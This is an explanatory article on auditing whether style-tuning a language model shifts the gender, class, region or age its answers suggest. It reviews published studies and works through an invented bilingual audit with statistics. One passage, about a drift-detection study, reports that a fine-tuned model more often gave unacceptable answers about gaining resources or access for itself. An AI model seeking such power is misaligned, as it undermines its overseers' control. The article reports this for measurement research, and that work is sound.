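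A wording change that has a separate effect in the text may be hard to separate from other changes in the model. Language models write one word at a time, so an answer that no longer opens with "I think" may continue differently. The restoration test counts those later differences as separate from the hedging, even if they appear whenever the model stops hedging. To find out whether the model can separate the changes, the developer has to tune it again with an instruction to keep the greetings, and check whether it can keep them without hedging.

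### Rewriting twice

Restoring hedges by hand is slow, so most developers would have a language model do it. But models tend to make other changes too, even when told not to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes correcting for this by comparing the rewrite with a second rewrite made from it, rather than with the original text.

To measure the effect of hedging in cover letters, a developer would have a model make each hedged letter direct, then have it make the direct version hedged again. The estimate is

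effect of removing hedges = average of (score of direct rewrite − score of re-hedged rewrite)

Suppose the originals average 2.60, the direct rewrites 2.90 and the re-hedged ones 2.80. Comparing the direct rewrites with the originals suggests that removing the hedges raises the score by 0.30. Comparing them with the re-hedged texts gives an effect of 0.10. The other 0.20 comes from changes the model makes to any text it rewrites, such as correcting the grammar.

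Reber and colleagues built the method to find out what reward models respond to, and they tested it on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. When GPT-4o rewrote a review to change its opening, it also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 with its typos, −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and still −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and correctly shows no effect, because neither has typos. With more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

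They also tried the method on a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, which is closer to a demographic classifier. Length should hardly affect its labels. When they selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a large effect of length, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero throughout. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

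Their proof that the method works requires two assumptions: the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and these changes add the same amount to the score whatever else is in the text. The second assumption rules out the kind of interaction in the table above.

The assumption about direction is the riskier one for hedging. Correcting typos is harmless because a model does it whether it is adding hedges or removing them. But a model may make a letter friendlier when it adds hedges and colder when it removes them. That difference in friendliness doesn't cancel, so the method attributes its effect to the hedges, which is the mistake the developer is trying to avoid. Double rewriting therefore doesn't replace counting greetings and exclamation marks in both versions.

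Reber and colleagues found that removing a feature from texts that have it can have a substantially different effect from adding it to texts that don't. A developer who is tuning hedges away should therefore start with hedged texts.

### How models score hedged interview answers

The published experiments on hedging mostly measure how language models treat someone who hedges. They don't measure who readers think is writing.

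*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) pairs a hedged answer with a confident one for each of 100 job interview questions, mostly for software engineers. Seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Command R+, played the interviewer. Each model conducted 40 simulated interviews, 20 with only hedged answers and 20 with only confident ones. In each interview, the model scored ten answers from 1 to 5, then decided whether the candidate should advance.

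Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. Every model scored the confident answers higher, by between 0.41 points (a small DeepSeek model) and 1.30 (Llama 3.3 70B), and candidates who hedged were less likely to advance. The hedged average was 20% lower than the confident one. The paper says 25.6% lower, which is roughly the gap as a share of the hedged average.

The gap probably overstates the effect of hedging because the paired answers differ in more than hedging. Asked about balancing several projects, the hedging candidate says "I try to prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact", while the confident one says "I use task management tools, set clear priorities". Only the second answer mentions tools, so a fair interviewer might prefer it for its content. Kharchenko and colleagues checked the pairs by hand and considered them equivalent. They also note that the models complained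 about missing detail in most interviews of both kinds, 60 of 66 with hedged answers and 53 of 66 with confident ones. Those counts measure only how often the models complained, so they can't rule out that a difference in content affected the scores.

Even if hedging caused the whole gap, it might lower women's average score only slightly relative to men's. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study by Olof Arnell in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in job interviews and men used 20.3. One of the sample hedged answers has a single "I think" in 18 words, or about 56 hedges per 1,000. If that answer is typical and the penalty is proportional to the number of hedges, women's extra 1.8 hedges per 1,000 words would lower their average score by about 0.02 points. People of any gender who hedge a lot would lose much more.

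In a test related to region, also from the same paper, Kharchenko and colleagues removed words such as "the" and "a" from the answers, as speakers of languages without articles often do in English. Four of the seven models scored these answers significantly differently from the originals. The paper gives only p-values for this test, which don't show how large the differences were.

### Gender-associated wording in prompts

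*It's How You Ask* tested the wording of users' requests. It used 427 real prompts, of which 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each prompt in two ways. One version added wording that earlier research associates with women, including hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and "we". The other was more direct, with fewer hedges and "I" in place of "we". Four older models then answered both versions: GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

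The direct prompts generally produced slightly more complex and formal documents. On a formality score based on parts of speech, GPT-4's emails averaged 63.1 for the direct prompts and 60.2 for the others, and its job applications averaged 67.7 and 66.0, respectively. These differences were statistically clear but small. The documents didn't differ significantly in politeness, even though the prompts differed greatly in it.

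Because the prompts changed several features at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of hedges. People also rated the direct prompts more realistic (4.33 out of 5) than the women-associated ones (3.35). One women-associated prompt, about a cover letter, included the phrase "maybe we could work together to sort of polish up". Comparing two rewrites by the same model, as double rewriting does, cancels out any habits the model has whichever way it rewrites. But the difference in realism suggests that GPT-4 also had habits in only one direction, so the models may have been responding partly to odd prompts.

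The researchers then asked whether the replies were plainer merely because they copied the prompts' hedges, tag questions, adjectives and "we". They used *mediation analysis*, which estimates by regression what a restoration test measures by editing. In an audit of tuned directness, it would calculate

indirect effect = a × b

where a is the change in some other feature caused by the tuning, and b is the difference in score that goes with one unit of that feature among answers from the same version. If tuning removes 1.5 exclamation marks per answer, and each exclamation mark goes with a score 0.08 points lower, the indirect effect is −1.5 × −0.08 = 0.12. Exclamation marks would then explain 0.12 of the 0.40-point shift.

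Mediation analysis can mislead because b is only a correlation between a feature and the signal. Answers about birthday parties may have more exclamation marks than answers about tax, and they may also sound more feminine because of their subject. The analysis would then attribute the topic's effect to the punctuation. Editing only the exclamation marks avoids this because the topic stays the same, so mediation analysis is best used to choose which features to restore first.

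*It's How You Ask* found that copied features were partial mediators for only a few outcomes. The four features together accounted for 34% of the variation in the length of GPT-4's emails, but less than 1% of the variation in their readability.

In a small additional test, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters and judged which writer seemed more competent. It chose the writer of the direct-prompt document 25 times and the other writer 11 times, and nearly all the rest were ties. The split on seniority was closer, at 45 to 34. All these judgments came from the model that wrote the documents, and they cover less than half of the job applications. A developer could give the same pairs to human readers and also ask about the writer's gender and education.

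In the first of three programming studies in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) collected prompts from 15 men and 13 women. The women hedged more with modal verbs, such as "can" in "can you". A classifier predicted gender from the prompts only weakly, with an F1 score of about 0.6.

In the second study, people solved programming tasks with a chatbot's help, and language models reviewed the resulting code. The models approved 70.6% of women's submissions and 62.9% of men's, although women's and men's code was equally likely to pass its tests. This is weak evidence of a bias in women's favour, because the analysis treats 1,067 reviews as independent when they cover only 97 submissions, and several models could easily have reacted to the same quirk in one person's code. Because the models judged code, the result also doesn't show any effect of hedging.

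The third study varied the wording of prompts across models from several companies. Some prompts used adjectives emphasising performance and efficiency, which the researchers treated as masculine, and others used adjectives emphasising clarity and collaboration. Some also introduced the user as "Jack" or "Sarah". The share of programs that passed their tests stayed between 54% and 57%. The feminine wording produced longer code with higher maintainability scores, one of the study's clearest differences. But a request for clarity could produce clearer code whether or not the model associates clarity with women. The prompts didn't vary hedging.

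### Changing only the gender

Researchers can also test the link between style and gender in reverse, by changing only the gender in a prompt and measuring the style of the reply. If the style changes, the model has learned to associate the two. Fadaei and colleagues did this for the chatbot's own voice by telling models to sound masculine or feminine, but they didn't measure how much the directness changed.

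*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* varied the gender of the person receiving a message. It used 150 requests for personal messages, such as asking "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts, and 150 for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience. Thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrote the messages. Three refused too many of the political requests, which left ten for the arguments.

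GPT-4o compared each pair on 19 qualities, scoring the difference from −3 to 3. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the two scores. The size of the differences varied by model, but across models, text for women tended to be more polite, affectionate and focused on relationships, and text for men more direct and focused on tasks. GPT-5-mini showed a similar pattern in 15 other languages.

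The average differences were modest, totaling at most about 4 points across the 19 qualities for personal messages, or roughly 0.2 points each. The judge's instructions discouraged scores of zero, so even a barely noticeable difference could count as a full point. A second judge from another company ranked the qualities similarly, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. Replacing words like "woman" with neutral ones hardly changed the results, so the judge wasn't simply reacting to those words.

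Some of the differences came from content. One model's argument for lowering the voting age covered reproductive rights when the audience was female, and work and taxes when it was male. The instructions also described the model as a skilled rhetorician who can persuade "different target groups", which may have led it to tailor the text. The judge's definition of politeness included hedging, but the study didn't score hedging separately, so its results can't show whether the models hedged more when writing to women.

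The association from gender to directness can be much weaker from directness to gender. Suppose a model gives direct answers 60% of the time when told to sound like a man and 50% of the time when told to sound like a woman. If both instructions are equally common, only about 55% of its direct answers come from the masculine instruction. Readers may also have different associations from the model. The reverse test is therefore a reason to measure how directness affects perceived gender, not a substitute for measuring it.

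Changing only the user's name usually has a smaller effect. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, replayed the first messages of real chats as if the user had a different name. It tested six of OpenAI's models, all now old, and used a language model to compare the replies. It found no significant difference between genders in qualities such as accuracy and clarity.

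The researchers also looked for replies that reinforced a harmful stereotype. For example, "ECE" projects could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and a chatbot would reinforce a stereotype if it suggested the first kind to a woman and the second to a man. Because chatbots vary their replies anyway, the researchers subtracted the rate of reply pairs that reversed a stereotype from the rate of pairs that reinforced one. The result was below 0.1% overall. It was highest for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% when GPT-3.5-turbo wrote stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. In the four models they compared before and after reinforcement learning, biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterward.

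We can learn little about style-tuning from these small figures, because the test measured stereotypes and quality, and a reply can become more direct without a change in either. As Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, swapping names also misses differences in how groups of users write. *It's How You Ask* tested both names and wording by adding an instruction to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name. The names did not significantly affect the complexity of the replies, but the difference in wording still did.

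## A complete audit worked through with numbers

A company runs an assistant that answers questions about homes, money and official rules in English and Polish. Users complain that its answers are vague, so the company fine-tunes it to hedge less. Before the release, a team checks whether the tuning has also changed the gender, class, region or age that the answers suggest. The company and all the figures in this example are invented.

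The team compares the tuned model with a placebo model trained on the same prompts but with answers of ordinary directness. The company deliberately gave its assistant a feminine voice in Polish, so the assistant says "sprawdziłam" ("I checked") rather than the masculine "sprawdziłem".

Both models run with the product's own settings, including whether they reason before answering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* shows how much the reasoning setting can matter. In it, a model fine-tuned on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, was asked about gaining resources or access for itself. The model gave acceptable answers about 1 percentage point less often than a control when it reasoned first, and 30 points less often when it didn't. Reasoning may affect style differently, but a team couldn't tell by testing only one setting.

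### Setting the limit before seeing results

The team first decides how small a shift it can ignore. It rescales every reader's rating to run from 0 to 1 and sets the limit at 0.03 in either direction:

| Trait | What readers report | A shift of 0.03 means |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 (very feminine) to 5 (very masculine) | 0.12 points |
| Class | a rung on a ladder from 1 to 10 | 0.27 rungs |
| Region | 1 to 5, from surely American to surely British, or from southern to northern Poland | 0.12 points |
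| Age | an age from 20 to 60 | 1.2 years |

The limit for gender comes from a pilot in which readers rated men's forum advice 0.06 more masculine than women's. The team decided that a shift of half that gap, 0.03, would matter. It has no such pilot for the other traits, so it uses the same limit for them and acknowledges in its written plan that this is a guess.

There is no general rule for choosing a limit. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision and justifying the answer openly. Some fields have a convention. Drug regulators, for example, treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. There is no agreed convention for perceived identity.

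Choosing the limit afterwards would let the team place it just beyond whatever shift it had found. Kaplan (2026) avoided this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, a similar but real audit that tested whether ways of making a model cheaper to run also make its answers worse. Kaplan fixed a limit of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before generating any answers, and wrote predictions for every method into the analysis script.

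### How many prompts

In the pilot, the difference between the two models' scores for the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.25, with three readers rating each answer. The usual formula for the number of prompts is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ δ² = 2.8² × 0.25² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 544

where δ is the shift the team wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.03. Turned around, the formula means that an audit can reliably detect shifts of at least 2.8 standard errors.

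The 0.25 may be off, because the spread depends on the model. With the same 30 questions, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* could detect a change of about 3 percentage points in one model, but only changes of at least about 8 to 11 points in another, whose answers varied more.

A bigger problem with 544 is that it applies to a single test. The team has eight tests, for four traits in two languages, so each needs a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% threshold by eight replaces 1.96 with 2.73 and raises the number of prompts needed to nearly 890. The team settles on 900 prompts per language, which gives a standard error of 0.25 ÷ √900, or 0.0083.

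### Why more ratings can't replace prompts

With three readers per answer and two models, the team collects 5,400 ratings in each language but only 900 independent pieces of evidence about how tuning affects answers. Ratings of the same answer share its topic and wording, so they tend to agree for reasons unrelated to the general effect of tuning.

Suppose the team had used only 50 prompts and had 100 readers rate each answer. The average shift would then have a margin of error of 0.036, given the earlier figures for how much readers disagree and how much the true shift varies between prompts. Someone who treated all 10,000 ratings as independent would calculate a margin of 0.012 and could easily mistake a quirk of those 50 prompts for an effect of the tuning. Hiring ten times as many readers would barely reduce the true margin, and generating more answers to each prompt would also help only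 up to a limit.

A mixed-effects model can represent both prompts and readers:

rating = average + shift × T + prompt's level + prompt's own shift × T + reader's level + reader's own sensitivity × T + noise

T is 1 for a tuned answer and 0 for a placebo answer. Analysts often leave out the term that lets the effect of tuning vary by prompt. This assumes that tuning changes every answer equally, and it makes the error bars too narrow. If the full model won't converge, the team can average each answer's ratings and resample whole prompts instead. That method ignores differences in how sensitive readers are to directness, which matter most when a few people do most of the rating. Here 270 readers per language rate 20 answers each, and no reader sees both versions of an answer.

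The Polish prompts are translations of the English ones, so the team analyses the two languages separately. When a result combines them, the team counts each prompt and its translation as one unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a real example, a maths test with 250 questions in ten languages. Counting the ten versions of each question as one unit instead of ten made the standard error 1.9 times larger.

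### The results

Tuning reduced hedges as intended, from 12 to 3 per 1,000 words in English and from 11 to 3 in Polish, while the average answer became only about 7% shorter. The table's marker counts exclude hedges, the tuned feature. Markers are per 1,000 words unless the table gives another unit. Positive shifts are towards masculine, higher class, British or northern Polish, and older.

| | Marker, placebo → tuned | Logistic regression | BERT | Readers | 90% interval for readers |
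|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, gender | exclamation marks: 4.0 → 1.5 | +0.061 | +0.048 | +0.050 | 0.036 to 0.064 |
| English, class | letters per word: 4.6 → 4.6 | +0.070 | +0.052 | +0.004 | −0.010 to 0.018 |
| English, region | British share of spellings: 11% → 11% | +0.003 | −0.006 | −0.002 | −0.016 to 0.012 |
| English, age | "I" and "me" outside hedges: 10 → 10 | −0.004 | +0.002 | +0.001 | −0.013 to 0.015 |
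| Polish, gender | gendered forms about itself: 6 → 2 | −0.002 | +0.006 | +0.045 | 0.031 to 0.059 |
| Polish, class | letters per word: 5.9 → 6.0 | +0.021 | +0.009 | +0.018 | 0.004 to 0.032 |
| Polish, region | regional words: 0.1 → 0.1 | +0.004 | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.019 to 0.009 |
| Polish, age | slang: 0.3 → 0.3 | +0.012 | +0.006 | +0.009 | −0.005 to 0.023 |

The classifiers' shifts are changes in calibrated probability, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.016.

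### Correcting for eight tests

If tuning had changed nothing, eight independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, explains that a trial needs a correction for multiple tests if success on any one of several outcomes would count as success, but not if every outcome has to succeed, because the trial can then succeed in only one way.

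The team will act if any one of the eight reader results shows a shift, so it needs to correct for multiple comparisons. It uses the Holm procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 8, the next with 0.05 ÷ 7, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Both gender results pass, with p-values below 0.0001. The third-smallest p-value, 0.031 for class in Polish, is above its threshold of 0.05 ÷ 6, or 0.0083, so the procedure stops there, although 0.031 would be significant if this were the only test.

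The team doesn't correct the classifier results and marker counts for multiple testing because they help explain what readers perceived, and the team won't base a decision on them alone. The FDA treats exploratory outcomes in the same way. This is valid only if the team wrote it down beforehand, because a team that could make a classifier its main result after seeing the table would be running 24 tests.

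Averaging the eight reader shifts into one score would hide the change in gender, which moved by more than the limit in both languages. The average is 0.015, well inside the limit. In a preliminary run for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the overall score across seven dimensions also stayed still while two of them shifted.

### "No shift found" and "smaller than the limit"

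Six of the eight results are not significant after correction. Tuning may still have shifted those six, because a small or noisy study can miss real shifts. To rule out a shift large enough to matter, the team needs an *equivalence test*.

The standard method, which Tomek and colleagues explain, is to run two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the true shift is +0.03 or more, and the second that it is −0.03 or less. If the team rejects both at the 5% level, it can conclude that the true shift lies between those limits. For class in English, the estimate of 0.004 is 3.1 standard errors below the upper limit and 4.1 above the lower one, so the team rejects both hypotheses. Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the limits gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each side is tested at the 5% level.

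By this test, five of the six shifts are smaller than the limit. The exception is perceived class in Polish, whose interval reaches 0.032. The team can't conclude either that tuning changed it or that any change is too small to matter.

Suppose a team had used only 100 prompts and got the same estimate of 0.004 for class in English. Its 90% interval would run from −0.037 to 0.045, which would rule out very little. The p-value would be higher than in the full audit, 0.87 instead of 0.63, but that would not be stronger evidence that nothing happened. With fewer than about 188 prompts, the interval would be wider than the limits even if the estimate were exactly zero, so no result could pass.

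A shift can also be statistically significant but smaller than the limit. Kaplan tested a speed-up method that in theory leaves a model's output unchanged. On one model, the quality score still fell by 0.14 points, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. By an ordinary test, this is a significant loss of quality. But the whole interval lies within Kaplan's limit of 0.3, so the equivalence test correctly classes the drop as too small to act on.

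Unlike ordinary tests, equivalence tests can be easier for a model to pass when readers are careless. If everyone clicked at random, the average shift would be close to zero in every row. The team therefore mixes in 60 pairs of answers that differ in a known way, such as an obvious change in the education that the vocabulary suggests. Readers' class ratings move by 0.12 on the relevant pairs, so inattention doesn't explain the small shift for class in English.

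The company's marketing department would like to announce that tuning changed no trait by more than the limit, which requires all eight equivalence tests to pass. No correction for multiple testing is necessary, but each added test lowers the chance that all of them pass. If every true shift were zero, each test would pass 95% of the time with 900 prompts, and all eight would pass about 66% of the time if they were independent. With 544 prompts, the figures would be 75% and 10%. *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that recovers some of this lost power by adjusting the significance level for how noisy the outcomes are and how strongly they correlate. The method can't help here because both gender shifts are plainly too large.

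### Reading the table row by row

**Gender in English.** Both classifiers and the readers agree on the shift, which suggests a real change in wording that people notice. The table doesn't show whether the missing hedges or the missing exclamation marks caused it, so the team runs the restoration test, which puts the greetings and exclamation marks back into the tuned answers but not the hedges. The readers' shift falls from 0.050 to 0.036, so most of it seems to come from the missing hedges.

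**Class in English.** The classifiers' scores shift but the readers' judgments don't. The most likely explanation is that the classifiers learned to associate hedges with lower-status writers, an association these readers don't make. The weights of the logistic regression support this, since hedges account for 0.058 of its 0.070 shift. Deleting only the hedges from the placebo's answers is a sharper test. It shifts both classifiers' scores almost as much as before but leaves the readers' judgments unchanged.

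If deleting the hedges hadn't changed the classifiers' predictions, the team would have suspected some other trace of the fine-tuning and compared the classifiers' error rates on the two versions. Either way, the company shouldn't announce that its assistant now sounds upper-class. The change might still affect a recruiter's software that relied on a similar classifier, so the team should keep the result in the audit's records.

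**Region in English.** The score did not change, and the interval rules out a shift as large as the limit. The answers could still have come to sound more Scottish or more Texan, because the score measures only the contrast between British and American English.

**Age in English.** Tuning left the average guessed age unchanged but made the guesses vary less from answer to answer. The variance of the answers' average guesses fell from 75 to 57 squared years, a ratio of 1.3, but both figures include noise from disagreement between readers. Individual readers' guesses about the same answer have a variance of 135, so averaging three readers per answer adds 135 ÷ 3 = 45 to each figure. Subtracting this noise leaves 30 and 12, a compression ratio of 2.5. The average guessed age fell from 46 to 43 for answers about pensions and rose from 30 to 33 for answers about video games.

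Either the tuned model writes in a more uniform voice, or its text gives readers fewer clues and they are guessing a typical age. Readers' stated confidence hasn't changed, which favours the first explanation. The team had set no limit for compression, so it reports the ratio as exploratory and plans to set a limit next time.

**Gender in Polish.** The readers' judgments changed after tuning but the classifiers' predictions didn't, so readers are probably responding to something the classifiers can't detect. The marker count suggests that this is feminine verb endings. The share of answers with at least one feminine form fell from 40% to 12%. Many of the placebo's feminine forms were in hedges such as "powiedziałabym, że" ("I'd say that"), which tuning removed. The classifiers can't detect this change because the team reduced every verb to its dictionary form before training them, to stop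 the endings from deciding every prediction. "Sprawdziłam" and "sprawdziłem" (the feminine and masculine forms of "I checked") therefore become the same input.

To test this, the team takes placebo answers whose only feminine form is in a hedge and replaces that hedge with "myślę, że" ("I think that"), which doesn't show gender. Readers rate the edited answers 0.15 more masculine than the originals. Tuning removed the feminine forms from 28% of all answers, so their loss would account for a shift of 0.28 × 0.15 = 0.042, nearly all of the 0.045 observed. If the swap hadn't changed the ratings, the next explanation to test would have been the loss of hedging itself.

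For class in Polish, all the estimates shift in the same direction, but only one classifier's shift is clearly larger than its margin of error. Only more prompts can resolve this uncertainty. If the true shift is 0.018, an 80% chance of showing that it is below the limit would require about 2,700 prompts. These should be new, because adding to the old ones until the interval fits within the limit would bring back the false alarms that the correction was supposed to prevent.

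In Polish, the shifts in region and age are both smaller than the limit. However, the count of regional words is nearly useless because the assistant hardly ever uses words such as "na pole", which people around Kraków say for "outside" where most Poles say "na dwór". All the evidence on region therefore comes from the readers.

The team also wants to know whether the gender shift is larger for some topics than for others. Such differences can be large. In Kaplan's audit, storing a model's numbers less precisely lowered its quality score by 0.1 points on simple arithmetic problems and by 1.1 points on multi-step maths. But the company's 900 prompts are spread over nine topics, and 100 prompts per topic are enough to reliably detect only shifts of about 0.07 or larger. Its topic figures can therefore reveal little except a topic with an unusually large shift.

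### The decision

A shift larger than the limit is a reason to retune if its cause can be separated from the style the company wanted. That is at least partly true of both gender shifts.

In English, the company can keep the greetings without bringing back the hedges. In Polish, it can train the assistant to report what it did in the first person, as in "sprawdziłam przepisy" ("I checked the regulations"), which is direct and still feminine. Such repairs sometimes weaken the intended style, but not always. When Cho and colleagues asked one model to be expert and also efficient, its answers won 61% of comparisons on expertise, against 60% without the repair. A model asked to be curious and also informative dropped from 87% to 67% on curiosity. A greeting rarely affects how a claim is worded, so keeping the greetings may make the text only slightly less direct.

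The team then tests the retuned model on 900 new prompts in each language. Reusing the old prompts would be misleading, because results that stand out in a first test tend to be partly due to chance. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a change of about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run shrank to 12 on newly written questions. In the team's new test, hedges remain at 3 per 1,000 words. The gender shift in Polish falls to 0.012, with a 90% interval from −0.002 to 0.026, which is inside the limit. In English it falls only to 0.034, with an interval from 0.020 to 0.048.

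The company accepts the 0.034 shift because nearly all of it comes from the missing hedges, and restoring them would undo the tuning that users asked for. The assistant is also speaking for itself, so the shift misrepresents nobody. If the same model were tightening people's cover letters, the shift would change how employers see the applicants, and the company would have to let applicants choose whether to remove their hedges.

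The published summary gives the limits and the reasons for them, all eight reader results with their intervals, and the fall in hedging on a separate line. It also lists the narrower range of ages and the classifiers' shift for class, even though the readers' results didn't show that shift. It lists class in Polish as "unresolved", and the company pays for the 2,700 prompts.
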